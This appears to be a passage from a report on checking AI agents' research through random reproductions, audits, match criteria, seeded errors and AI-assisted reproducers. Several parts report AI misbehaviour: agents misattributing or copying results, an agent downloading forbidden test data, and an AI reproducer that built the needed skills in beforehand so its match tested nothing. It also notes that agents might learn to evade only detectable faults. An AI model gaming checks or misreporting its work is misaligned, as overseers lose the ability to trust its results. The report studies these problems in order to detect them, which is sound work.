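One assumption is that the checks are accurate. If the error rate is 10% but reproducers expose only 60% of faults, they will redo 25% of the experiments instead of 55%, and 8.5% of all results will still be faulty. False alarms increase the number of experiments redone. At an error rate of 2%, wrongly failing 5% of sound experiments raises the share redone from 9% to 31%. People should therefore confirm a failure before they go back to checking every experiment.

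The plan also assumes that production is in "statistical control". *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman) defines this as each item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that there is still a limit without this assumption, but it is a different one, which is 38% for i = 30 and f = 5%. In the worst case, all 30 experiments pass the full check, and then every experiment is faulty until reproducers pick one. On average, 19 faulty experiments get through before that happens, so 19 out of every 50 results are faulty and uncorrected.

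Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this limit unrealistic, since only an all-knowing "evil demon" could time the faults so well. But a bug in a shared script could do similar damage once. If it appears while the laboratory is redoing only 5% of experiments, an average of 19 affected experiments will go unchecked before reproducers pick one, no matter how many unaffected experiments there are. When reproducers find an affected experiment, they should therefore also check earlier ones that used the same script. Derman and colleagues similarly proposed that factory inspectors who find a faulty item go back and check the whole batch it came from.

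Hryniewicz thinks the plan's weakest point is that a single failure brings back full checking, because frequent changes are hard to organise. This would be a bigger problem for a laboratory whose agents finish hundreds of experiments a week, since it can't find enough people to redo them at short notice. In one variant he describes, inspectors return to full checking only if they find a second fault soon after the first. In another, they reduce the fraction they check in several steps as good results accumulate. A laboratory could also apply the plan separately to each codebase, so that one failure doesn't trigger checks on unrelated work.

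The laboratory can still estimate its error rate if it changes the fraction. It can weight each fault as before, counting a fault found during full checking as 1 and a fault found when 5% of experiments were being redone as 20.

### Whether random checks improve the work

So far the checks have only found existing faults. Researchers have simulated competing laboratories to estimate how much the checks could also deter careless work.

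*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) presents a model in which laboratories that put less effort into each study publish more, but also report more false positives, meaning effects that don't exist. The laboratories that publish most are the most likely to produce new "child" laboratories, which inherit their level of effort, so over time effort falls to the minimum. Redoing randomly chosen studies didn't prevent this, even when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory lost 100 times what it had gained from the original result if a replication failed. Some careless laboratories always escaped the penalty, and the most successful of those had the most children. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* reports an independent attempt to reproduce these results, which found a coding error in the original but supported its conclusions.

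Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, added audits to this model. They simulated 100 laboratories, each starting with enough effort to keep its chance of a false positive at 5%. At regular intervals, auditors randomly picked one laboratory with at least 50 papers and no previous audit. They checked its whole record and closed it if its false positive rate was among the worst third. If it stayed open, it and its parent and child laboratories each increased their effort by 5 points on a scale of 1 to 100.

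Without audits, only 0.2% of the simulations avoided a collapse in quality, in which the chance of a false positive rose to 67%. The share that avoided it was 18% when auditors covered 0.59% of all papers, 71% when they covered 1.35%, and 95% when they covered 1.94%.

Barnett and colleagues ruled out rerunning experiments in their audits because it would take too long. They instead assumed that auditors could see each laboratory's true false positive rate, which they call their most questionable assumption. Adding random errors of up to about 20% to the auditors' counts did not make the audits less effective, but those errors were as likely to make a laboratory look better as worse, whereas the errors in real checks are mostly missed faults.

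In a separate set of simulations, auditors could only look for visible mistakes, which appeared in a quarter of the papers with false positives. With these audits, the average number of false positives per 100 papers fell from 30.2 to 12.3. But results varied between simulations, from 12.3 to 41.5 without audits and from 4.2 to 34.9 with them. Only 53% of the simulations with audits avoided the collapse.

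#### Where the improvement came from

Nearly all the improvement came from laboratories trying harder. Barnett and colleagues changed one assumption at a time, keeping the share of papers that auditors covered at about 1.35%:

| Change to the simulation | Simulations that avoided the collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Auditors never close a laboratory | 90% |
| Nobody tries harder after an audit | 0.4% |
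| Only the audited laboratory tries harder | 5% |
| Only its parent and child laboratories try harder | 43% |
| Effort rises by 1 point instead of 5 | 100% |
| Effort rises by 10 points instead of 5 | 9% |
| All laboratories start with low effort | 0% |

Barnett and colleagues write that extra effort by the audited laboratories helped more than extra effort by their relatives, but the figures in their table indicate the opposite. The large increase in effort did badly because laboratories that became much more careful published less and lost out to careless ones. Audits also failed when every laboratory was careless from the start, which Barnett and colleagues say may be true of science now.

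The simulation assumed that audits make people try harder, so it isn't evidence that they do. It shows only that, if audits have this effect, a small number of them could be enough. Smaldino and McElreath's different result supports this reading, since the laboratories in their model never changed their methods after a failed replication. Barnett and colleagues suggest a trial with five to ten real laboratories to see how they react to audits.

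#### What could take the place of effort

AI agents don't worry about their careers, so something else would have to make them work more carefully after a failed check. There are at least three possibilities, but there is little evidence for any of them.

A laboratory could use the results to choose between AI systems. Closing bad laboratories achieved almost nothing by itself in the simulation, but the simulation had 100 laboratories and each audit removed at most one. If a laboratory does most of its research with one model, switching to a more reliable one could improve thousands of experiments at once. The simulation also suggests that careless agents could spread as careless laboratories did, if teams prefer whichever agent gives them the most positive results and copy its prompts and settings from one another.

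Developers could also train agents by rewarding reports whose results are successfully reproduced. This would change the agents' behaviour more directly than an audit changes a person's. But agents might then learn to avoid only the faults that reproducers can find.

A cheaper idea is to tell agents that people may redo their work. The agents in *Into the Unknown* received the rules on honest reporting in advance, yet most of their papers failed the integrity check. All the agents received the rules, so we don't know whether the rules helped. A laboratory could test the warning by including it in a random half of its tasks and comparing the error rates, although this would probably take hundreds of reproductions, as comparing two models would.

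The team that assigns the work and signs the report is the closest match to the laboratories in the simulation. It can respond to a failed check by writing better instructions, reading the logs or giving its agents fewer tasks at once. How much pressure it feels to do so will depend partly on how likely it is to get caught. If people redo 2% of experiments and expose 60% of the faults in those they redo, the chance of exposing any one faulty experiment is only 1.2%. But a team that signs 200 reports a year, 20 of them faulty, has a 21% chance of having at least one fault exposed. If people redo 10% of experiments, that chance rises to 71%.

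The team should also remain eligible for selection after a check. Barnett and colleagues never audited a laboratory twice, because they thought people would consider it unfair, but they point out that a laboratory that can't be audited again has a reason to reduce its effort. Under Dodge's plan, by contrast, a failure leads to more checks. If a team has to help with those checks, the extra work might be enough of a penalty to make it more careful, though nobody has tested this with AI-run research.

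## Carrying out a reproduction and judging the result

People can unintentionally bias the comparison between a reproduced result and the original. A reproducer who knows the reported number may keep looking for bugs until her code produces it, then stop. If nobody has defined a match in advance, people can choose a generous or strict definition depending on whether they like the result.

### The steps in order

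1. A coordinator assigns the experiment to someone with the right skills and no stake in the result. This rules out the team that gave the agent its task, people whose own projects rely on the result, and anyone who has argued against it.
2. The coordinator hands over only what the chosen depth allows, with the reported results cut out.
3. Before the work starts, the coordinator writes down which result to compare, how many random seeds the reproducer will run, and how large a difference still counts as a match.
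4. The reproducer does the work without seeing the reported value, then locks her code and her result.
5. The coordinator compares the two results by the written rule and records the verdict.
6. The two of them open the original code and logs to find the cause of any mismatch. They should also do this after a match, because two people can make the same mistake.

The reproducer will usually have questions about the description. She should send them to the coordinator, who can look up the answers in the logs and reply without revealing any results. Her questions also serve as a record of what the report left out.

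*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, in which 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from three journals, working in much the same order. Each team chose one key result before collecting data, sent its plan to the original authors for comment and registered it publicly. Afterwards, a second analyst independently repeated each team's analysis. The teams knew the original results, because they used them to decide how many participants to recruit. A laboratory can avoid this weakness by withholding the agent's numbers from the teams.

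A case from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology shows why people have to agree on how to judge a reproduction before they see its result. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a replication that tested whether a type of drug works on cells from a bone cancer. The team couldn't get all the original cell lines, and the reviewers who approved its plan raised no concerns about using others from the same cancer. When the drug had no statistically significant effect, reviewers objected to the cell lines. They also objected to the timing of one experiment, although it was identical to the original's. They wanted the team to call the result "inconclusive", but the team refused. The reviewers may have been right about the cell lines, but it would take another experiment to find out.

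When a report contains many numbers, the coordinator should also look at the mismatches together. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), AI agents repeated a published analysis of X-rays from a black hole system. They were told to report any difference of more than three standard errors, and not to tune the analysis towards the published values. No difference was that large, but all ten measurements of how strongly the X-rays were polarised came out below the published values, by 0.2 to 2.4 standard errors. If the measurements had been independent, the chance of all ten being low would have been about 1 in 1,000. The real chance was higher because they came from the same observations, but the pattern did result from the way the analysis weighted individual X-ray detections.

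### What counts as a match

Replication can be defined simply as repeating a study's method and getting the same result, but Nosek and Errington (2017) point out in *Making sense of replications* that "the same" is hard to define. A replication can succeed under one reasonable definition and fail under another.

Suppose an agent reports that a new training schedule raises a small model's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. It trained the model with and without the schedule on each of five random seeds, and the gains were 1.0, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from 1.1 to 2.9. Two people then redo the experiment separately. Both find an average gain of 0.6 points, with the same spread between seeds as the original. One ran 3 seeds, which gives an interval from −1.3 to 2.5, and the other ran 20, which gives an interval from 0.2 to 1.0.

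| Criterion | 3 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| The gain has the same direction as the original | Match | Match |
| The gain is statistically significant | No match | Match |
| The original estimate lies inside the reproduction's interval | Match | No match |
| The two intervals overlap | Match | No match |
| The two gains are equivalent to within half a point | Undecided | No match |

Both reproducers found the same gain, but their verdicts differ on four of the five criteria. The direction criterion is a weak test because a method that does nothing will appear to help half the time. The significance criterion tests only whether there is any gain, so a reproduction can pass with a gain less than a third as large as the one reported. The two interval criteria are easier to pass with imprecise results, since a reproducer who runs very few seeds gets an interval wide enough to include almost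 any value.

An equivalence test avoids that problem. The coordinator sets a margin beforehand, such as the smallest difference that would change a decision, and then calculates a confidence interval (90% by convention) for the difference between the two gains. The results match if the whole interval lies within the margin and don't match if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is undecided and someone has to run more seeds. With 3 seeds, the interval is −2.6 to −0.2, which crosses the margin's limit of −0.5, so the verdict is undecided. With 20 seeds, it is −2.1 to −0.7, so the results don't match.

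The original experiment needs enough seeds too. With only five, its result is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way, so no reproduction could show equivalence to within half a point, even if it also found a gain of exactly 2.0. If someone reruns the original code with 20 seeds and the reproducer also runs 20, the uncertainty about the difference falls to about 0.4 points. An equivalence test is usually the best choice for a claim about the size of a gain, but significance is enough for a claim that a method helps at all, provided the reproducer runs enough seeds to detect a gain worth having.

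The same disagreement between criteria appeared in both large replication projects. The cancer figures below come from *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) and cover effects that the original papers reported as positive and gave as numbers.

| Criterion | Psychology | Cancer biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | – | 79% |
| Same direction and statistically significant | 36% | 43% |
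| Original estimate inside the replication's 95% interval | 47% | 18% |
| Replication estimate inside the 95% prediction interval | – | 58% |
| Significant when original and replication are combined | 68% | 62% |

A 95% prediction interval is the range in which the new estimate should fall 95% of the time if both studies measure the same effect. An ordinary confidence interval is too narrow because it allows for chance error in only one of the studies. If both estimates have a standard error of e, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × e, or about 1.41e. The confidence interval extends only 1.96e to each side, and the difference will stay within that distance about 83% of the time, so about one reproduction in six will fall outside it even if nobody makes a mistake. The prediction interval extends 1.96 × 1.41e, or about 2.8e, to each side.

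### What the 36% meant

In the psychology project, 97 of the 100 original studies reported a positive result. If all those effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have been statistically significant, but only 35 were. Many people concluded that psychology had a "replication crisis".

In *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (2016), Gilbert, King and colleagues argued that the data were consistent with the opposite conclusion, that reproducibility in psychology is high. Many replications differed from the original studies in more than their participants. One measured Italians' attitudes towards African-Americans, although the original study had measured Americans'. To estimate how often such replications fail when the effect is real, Gilbert and colleagues used another project, Many Labs, in which 36 laboratories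 had each repeated the same set of studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the original and found that only 65.5% of the other laboratories' results fell inside its confidence interval. By that standard, 34 of 100 replications would fail even if every original finding were true. They also found that replications succeeded 59.7% of the time when the original researchers had endorsed the replication plan, and 15.4% of the time when they hadn't.

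In *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied that the Many Labs benchmark did not fit, because in about half of its failures the second laboratory had found a larger effect than the first, whereas only 5% of the psychology replications clearly exceeded the original. They calculated that if chance were the only source of error, 78.5% of the replications should have succeeded on the project's own interval criterion, but only 47.4% did. The Italian replication had in fact succeeded. The group without an endorsement included 18 original authors who had never answered and 11 who had voiced concerns. Authors who doubted their own finding may also have been less willing to endorse a test of it.

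Anderson and colleagues concluded that the data allow both optimistic and pessimistic readings and that neither is yet warranted. The optimistic reading is hard to reconcile with the fact that the replication found a smaller effect than the original in 83% of the pairs, when chance would have produced a smaller effect in about half. The original studies had therefore probably overestimated their effects, but it doesn't follow that only 36% of the findings were true. The psychologist Lakens (2016) called the interval criterion, which much of the argument depended on, "basically impossible to interpret" because there is no reliable benchmark for it.

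Before a laboratory publishes a failure rate, it needs to estimate how often reproductions fail even when the original result is correct. It can do this by having several people redo a few experiments that it has good reason to trust, under the same conditions and with the same criterion. The share of these attempts that fail is the false alarm rate, f, in the correction formula.

### When the reproducer may be wrong

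A failed reproduction counts against the original only if the reproducer did the work properly. The obvious sign of proper work is getting the right result, but the right result is what is in dispute. The sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who disagreed about whether early detectors had picked up gravitational waves, and he called this circular problem the experimenter's regress.

The reproducer can first test her work on a result that nobody disputes. Before she tries the new training schedule, she should show that her code gets the known score with the standard one. The cancer biology team built similar tests into its plans. In one experiment, at least 80% of the cells had to express a certain gene before the real test could begin. The team never reached that level, despite new cells and advice from the original authors, so it stopped and reported that it had not tested the original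 finding. If an AI-run experiment can't be redone for a reason like this, the coordinator should record it as untested instead of failed.

A second reproducer also helps. Suppose 10% of experiments are faulty, reproducers expose 70% of faults, and they wrongly fail 5% of sound experiments. When one reproducer reports a fault, the chance that the fault is real is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.045), or 61%. If another independently reports a fault in the same experiment, the chance rises to 96%. The 96% figure assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, but two people working from the same vague description may make the same mistake.

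Errington and colleagues set out to repeat 193 cancer biology experiments from 53 papers, but none of the papers described its experiments fully enough for the team to design a protocol. The original authors gave no help or never replied for 32% of the experiments. The team started 76 experiments and completed 50. Of the 76, 51 needed changes to the plan, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. An AI laboratory can avoid most of these problems because it usually has the agent's code.

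#### A journal that repeats everything

*Organic Syntheses*, a chemistry journal, makes it hard to blame a failed reproduction on the checkers. Before the journal publishes a procedure, chemists in the laboratory of one of its editors repeat every step. Under the journal's *Instructions for Authors* (Danheiser, 2025), the checkers must complete at least two successful runs of each step, at least one of them on exactly the authors' scale, and the yields should be no more than about 5% below those reported. If the checkers have problems, the editor asks the authors for advice. The journal then publishes the checkers' yields instead of the authors'.

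Even so, the editorial *Reproducibility in Chemical Research* reports that the journal rejected 7.5% of the articles submitted between 2010 and 2016 because the editors' laboratories could not get close enough to the reported results. Depth-First's *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013) gives a historical range of 3–12%. The chemists who submitted articles knew that someone would repeat their work, had to run each reaction at least twice themselves, and had described it in unusual detail. So some reproductions seem to fail even when everyone is careful.

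A laboratory could copy the one-sided margin for claims that a method does at least as well as stated, and could replace the agent's number with the reproducer's in its records. It should be more cautious about copying the practice of letting authors help reproducers. Advice and repeated attempts show whether a procedure can be made to work, so a laboratory that allows them will find fewer failures than one that gives reproducers only the written report.

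### Sorting the mismatches

A mismatch can come from an error in the original, an error by the reproducer, a vague description or chance. The coordinator can separate these in four steps:

1. Run the original code again with its original seeds. If it doesn't return the reported number, the report is wrong or the laboratory has lost part of the code or its settings.
2. Run both versions with more new seeds. If the difference disappears, it was chance.
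3. If it remains, swap one part at a time between the two versions, such as the data preparation, the training code or the scoring, until the part that causes the difference is clear.
4. Compare both versions of that part with the written description.

In the training-schedule example, the original code gives a gain of 2.0 with its five seeds and 1.9 with 20 new ones, so the gap between 2.0 and the reproducer's 0.6 is not chance. When the coordinator combines the agent's data preparation with the reproducer's training code, the gain is 1.8, so most of the difference comes from the data. The reproducer followed the description correctly, but the report doesn't mention that the agent's script had dropped all the long problems.

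| Cause | How to recognise it | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | The original departs from its description, or the description itself contains a mistake | As a fault, if it materially changes the result or conclusion |
| Reproducer error | The reproducer departed from a clear description | As a false alarm |
| Vague description | Both versions fit the description | As a fault only if the conclusion depends on the unstated choice |
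| Chance | The difference disappears with more seeds | As a fault only if the report claimed more certainty than its seeds support |

The dropped problems count as a fault, because readers would assume the gain of 2.0 points applies to the whole dataset. Someone other than the reproducer and the agent's team should decide whether a mismatch is a fault, preferably after seeing both versions of the disputed step without knowing who produced which. The laboratory can treat mismatches that nobody can explain like experiments that nobody could redo, and report the error rate as a range.

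#### Twelve defensible answers

If a paper describes its method vaguely, finding one reading that gives the published number is only weak evidence for the result. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents tried to reproduce a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. Every run confirmed that the stars cluster towards the centre, but the published measure of how far they spread, about 2.70 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years), kept coming out differently. The stated selection rule also produced nearly 30,000 stars, although the original analysis had used 18,000 to 20,000.

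Wang and colleagues identified three choices that the study had not specified: which of three samples of stars to use, whether to exclude stars near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a known offset in the distance measurements. These give 3 × 2 × 2, or 12, analyses. The team defined all 12 in advance and ran every one. The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one was about 2.70.

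Twelve answers over that range are only about 0.12 apart on average, so one might well have landed near 2.70 by luck. Better evidence for the matching analysis is that it used the offset correction, which the 2022 study mentions. The agents had read the number but didn't realise that it affected the later calculation until they saw the 12 results side by side. The description was therefore partly vague and partly misread, and a coordinator who had to choose a single cause would have recorded only one of these problems.

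Wang and colleagues also looked at 13 astronomy papers in *Nature* and judged that 11 left open at least one choice a reproducer would need to make, though that doesn't mean the papers were wrong. The study covers one field, and the 12 analyses concern a single number. Its text still has placeholders for the AI models' names and the code link, so other researchers can't yet check it properly.

The choices a description leaves open matter most when someone has a reason to prefer one answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different assigned personas analysed the same data and often used defensible methods to reach opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. The paper proposes having agents run many plausible analyses and judging a reported result by where it falls among their results. When a description is vague, a coordinator can do this on a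 small scale by listing the reasonable readings before running any of them, then reporting how many support the conclusion.

### Three claims from Kosmos

Kosmos is an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked three of its hypotheses about how cells and patients respond to radiation. They rebuilt each analysis on the same public data and compared the result with what randomly chosen genes would give. They counted one success, one failure and one ambiguous result.

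The claim that failed was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps to control damaged cells. Across four cell lines, the correlation was weak and in the wrong direction (−0.40), and 76% of random gene sets gave one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but "not supported", which they use elsewhere in the paper, is the better description, because four cell lines could hardly have confirmed it either. There are only 24 ways to rank four items, so even a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance 8% of the time (2/24).

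In the ambiguous case, Kosmos proposed a score based on 12 genes to predict which prostate cancer patients would relapse. The score ranked patients correctly 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only 1.7% of random 12-gene scores did as well. But on another measure, the difference in risk between patients with high and low scores, 37% of random scores did at least as well. If Nusrat and Nusrat had chosen one measure in advance, the verdict would have been clear whichever one they chose.

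The success was half of a hypothesis about two genes in breast cancer cells. Activity of the gene OGT predicted the response to radiation no better than a random gene's activity, but activity of CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes equalled. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, it would have ended up with a gene like this even if none of them mattered, since about 39 in every 10,000 do as well. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the data Kosmos had already analysed and that independent data would be better. A new-conditions test on other cell lines could help distinguish a real CDO1 effect from chance.

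Three hypotheses from one field can't establish an error rate for Kosmos. Nusrat and Nusrat also don't report comparing their code with Kosmos's, so where the results disagree, readers can't tell whether Kosmos made a mistake or the two analyses differed in some reasonable way.

### Planting errors to measure sensitivity

A laboratory can't learn its reproducers' sensitivity from ordinary reproductions, because nobody knows how many faults they missed. It has to plant faults, known as seeded errors, in some of the experiments it gives them and count how many they find. If they find 28 of 40, the sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval from 53% to 83%. The laboratory can measure their false alarm rate in the same way by including some unaltered experiments that have already passed a thorough check. Both figures also help with the experimenter's regress, since a reported fault is more believable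 when the person reporting it has caught planted faults and passed sound work.

To plant a fault, a staff member who won't do any of the reproductions copies a well-checked experiment, changes the code, reruns it and has an agent write a new report from the results. The rerun is needed because the old logs could be inconsistent with the changed code, and the reproducer could notice that without finding the fault itself. Misattributed numbers are an exception, because that fault is itself a mismatch between the report and the logs. The laboratory should plant every kind of fault it cares about and calculate the sensitivity for each kind separately.

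The danger is that someone mistakes a planted result for a real one. Agents make this more likely, because they search shared files and may build new experiments on whatever they find. A few precautions keep the record clean:

- Alter only copies, and store them where other researchers and agents can't find them.
- Keep a sealed list of the planted faults, with one person responsible for it.
- Reveal each planted fault as soon as the reproducer has filed her verdict, before anyone acts on it or blames the team named on the report.
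- Keep the copies out of any data used to train models.
- Leave them out of the error rate. If 12 of 100 real experiments fail and 7 of 10 planted faults are caught, pooling them would raise the failure rate from 12% to 17%.

Reproducers should know that some of their assignments contain planted faults, but not which ones. Knowing this may make them search harder, which is fine as long as they search every experiment equally hard. If they can recognise the assignments with planted faults, for instance from odd file dates, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

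Reproducers will probably catch a somewhat larger share of planted mistakes than of real ones, because people plant the mistakes they can think of, and these tend to be the ones that other people look for. A laboratory can make the test more realistic by planting mistakes that earlier reproductions found in its agents' work, but it can't plant the ones that every reproducer has missed.

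## Using AI systems to help with or extend the human checks

People can redo only a small part of what agents produce, so a laboratory will want AI to do some of the checking. It could give its human reproducers an AI assistant, or have AI reproducers check some or all experiments on their own. Either way, the checks may become less independent of the work they test.

### When human reproducers use AI

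The best evidence on AI assistance comes from a randomised trial by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They put 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to rerun the code behind a published social science result, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two further tests of the result. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, code or data themselves.

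| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the result | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes until they did | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error is one that could affect the claim, such as a mistake in defining the main variable. The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o between February and November 2024, so the AI-led results don't show what AI can do now.

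The comparison between the other two groups is still useful because it concerns how people work with an assistant. The AI-assisted teams were no faster than the teams without AI and found fewer than half as many major errors. After adjusting for differences between the teams, Brodeur and colleagues put the gap at 1.0 major errors (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7). They suggest that people may have left some of the responsibility to the assistant. In focus groups held the following year, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, which the recorded times don't support. A laboratory that wants to know whether AI helps its reproducers should therefore measure their performance instead of asking them.

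The gap may depend on the software or on the people who use it, because human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than every other group. AI-assisted teams with more experience of AI tended to find errors sooner, though the evidence for this is weak. On average, teams missed 85% of the errors that the organisers knew about, and the estimates imply that even human-only teams missed nearly four in five.

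A small test points the other way. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), Queen, Ciucă and colleagues describe a research system that saves a record of every step, which a scientist can question through an "audit agent". They inserted errors into an AI-written paper and gave eight people an hour to find them. The four with an audit agent found 3.5 of the inserted errors on average, and the four with only the paper and the code found 0.25. The groups were very small, and the people with the audit agent also received the saved records, which may account for part of their success.

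Both results may be right. The errors in the second test were misstatements of what was in the code or the logs, so AI could find them largely by searching, which it does quickly. Many errors in the social science papers, such as a wrongly merged dataset, are harder to spot without understanding the analysis.

A reproducer can decide for herself how to split the data, compute the metric and set up the baseline, then lock her result before having an AI assistant search the original logs for the cause of any mismatch. If she needs AI to write code before she locks her result, she should use a model from a different developer than the original agent's. The same model may interpret a vague description the same way twice, so a match would be weak evidence that the result is right.

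### What AI reproducers can do alone

Researchers have tested AI systems that reproduce results on many more studies than people could redo. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 180 studies from the SCORE project. For each study, the model was given the paper, the data and one claim, and had to write and run its own analysis five times. It produced no usable effect size for 11 studies. For the other 169, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, and its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original 24% of the time.

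For 82 of these studies, the team could compare the model with the people who reanalysed the same data for Aczel and colleagues. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% of the studies, and the people did in 83%. The model's estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in 40% of the studies, compared with 28% for the people. The two were about equal at coming within 0.2 standard deviations, with 65% for the model and 66% for the people.

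This doesn't show that the model is the better reproducer. The people could choose any method they thought suitable, whereas the model had to test the paper's claim and could see the published result. It was told not to reuse the reported statistics, but its estimates still correlated much more strongly with the published effects (0.46) than with the human reanalyses (0.11). The model may have worked accurately, or the paper may have influenced its estimates, and we can't tell which from this study. If a paper is wrong, a reproducer influenced by it will tend to confirm the mistake.

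Holtdirk and colleagues also found that the model recovered the original effect almost as often from the abstract alone (22%) as from the full paper (24%). The model seems to have made little use of the paper's description of the method, so when its answer differs from the original, the reason may be its own choice of method and not a fault in the study.

Kohler and colleagues hid more from their agents. In early versions of their system, agents that could see the results often copied them, so the team removed all numerical results and gave the agents only the data, a description of the method and empty tables to fill in. Depending on the model and the software around it, between 78% and 91% of the agents' coefficients had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The best agent's coefficients fell inside the original 95% confidence interval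 more than 80% of the time.

People had already reproduced all 48 papers in this test, so a laboratory that treated every mismatch as a fault would have had many false alarms, even with the best agent. Some mismatches came from trivial differences, such as reporting in dollars when the data were in cents. When the team ran the same agent again on 20 of the papers, about half the coefficients differed significantly from those in the earlier run, although most tables were about as close to the original overall. A mismatch from a single AI run is a reason to run the agent again before a person investigates.

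#### Reproducing machine learning experiments

*Replica*, a set of 310 tasks from 100 machine learning and AI-for-science papers, is closer to the experiments that AI laboratories run. For each task, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026) removed one results figure from the paper. An agent then had an hour and part of one graphics processor to redo the experiment, usually on a smaller scale, and draw the figure. They also trained an agent, Faraday, a fairly small model that uses GPT-5.5 to write its code.

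Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the tasks from other sciences. It had trained on the machine learning tasks, so 60% is the fairer figure. An AI judge gave all the scores. Its rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts (0.19, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order). The experts agreed with one another only slightly more (0.30). The team had chosen tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks.

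The individual attempts are more informative than the scores. One figure to be reproduced came from a paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills by exploring and then uses them on new tasks. In its best attempt, Claude wrote a library that already contained the skills needed for the new tasks, so its experiment didn't test whether learnt skills transfer. An AI reproducer that takes such a shortcut can report a match without testing the claim, so its code and logs need the same checks for typed-in results as the original agent's.

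#### Finding planted faults

These three studies measured whether AI can reproduce published results. They don't show how often AI would notice that a result is wrong, because nobody planted errors for it to find.

Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project on classifying stars, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an audit agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the altered ones. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The auditor's average F1 score was 0.965 when it had access to the full record of the project and 0.268 when it had only the report. F1 combines the share of altered claims that the auditor found with the share of the claims it flagged that had been altered, and a perfect score is 1.

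Good records mattered as well as a good model. Auditors did worse with the records of Kosmos and of an ordinary coding agent, which were harder to search. In one Kosmos claim, the team changed the rate at which a classifier confused two rare types of star from 43% to 34%, and only 5 of 9 auditors noticed, because the right number was buried in a notebook's output. In a report by the coding agent, the team deleted a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it, and all three auditors missed the deletion.

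The score of 0.965 would be lower in practice, because far fewer than half of all claims are likely to be wrong. Suppose that when half the claims are altered, the auditor flags 96.5% of the altered ones, and 96.5% of its flags are correct. It then wrongly flags about 3.5% of sound claims. If 50 of 1,000 claims were wrong, it would flag about 48 of them along with about 33 sound claims, so about two in five flags would be false.

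The test also covered only claims that contradicted the project's own records, so it did not cover unfair comparisons that an agent reported accurately. But audit agents can sometimes help with deeper faults. In another project, an audit agent traced a suspicious set of predictions to a forbidden download of test data, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and redid the work from there.

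### Tracing numbers without a language model

Checking where a number came from doesn't always require a language model. Since most unsupported numbers in the *Into the Unknown* papers came from the wrong place in the agent's files, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks at the context of a number as well as its value. It works in four steps:

1. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the reported number.
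2. It scores each entry by how many words its label shares with the sentence or table cell that contains the number.
3. It repeats the search with ten nearby decoy values. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
4. It certifies the number only if the best entry scores above a fixed threshold and higher than those for all the decoys.

For example, one paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. The agent's files contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the program certified the reported number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify the result, and a human annotator agreed that it came from the wrong source.

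Annotators judged that 78 of 85 numbers the program certified came from the right result (92%, with a 95% interval from 84% to 97%). But the program certified only 23% of all the numbers, and annotators could also trace most of the uncertified ones (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A missing certificate therefore means that a person or another system still has to check the number, and is not evidence of a fault.

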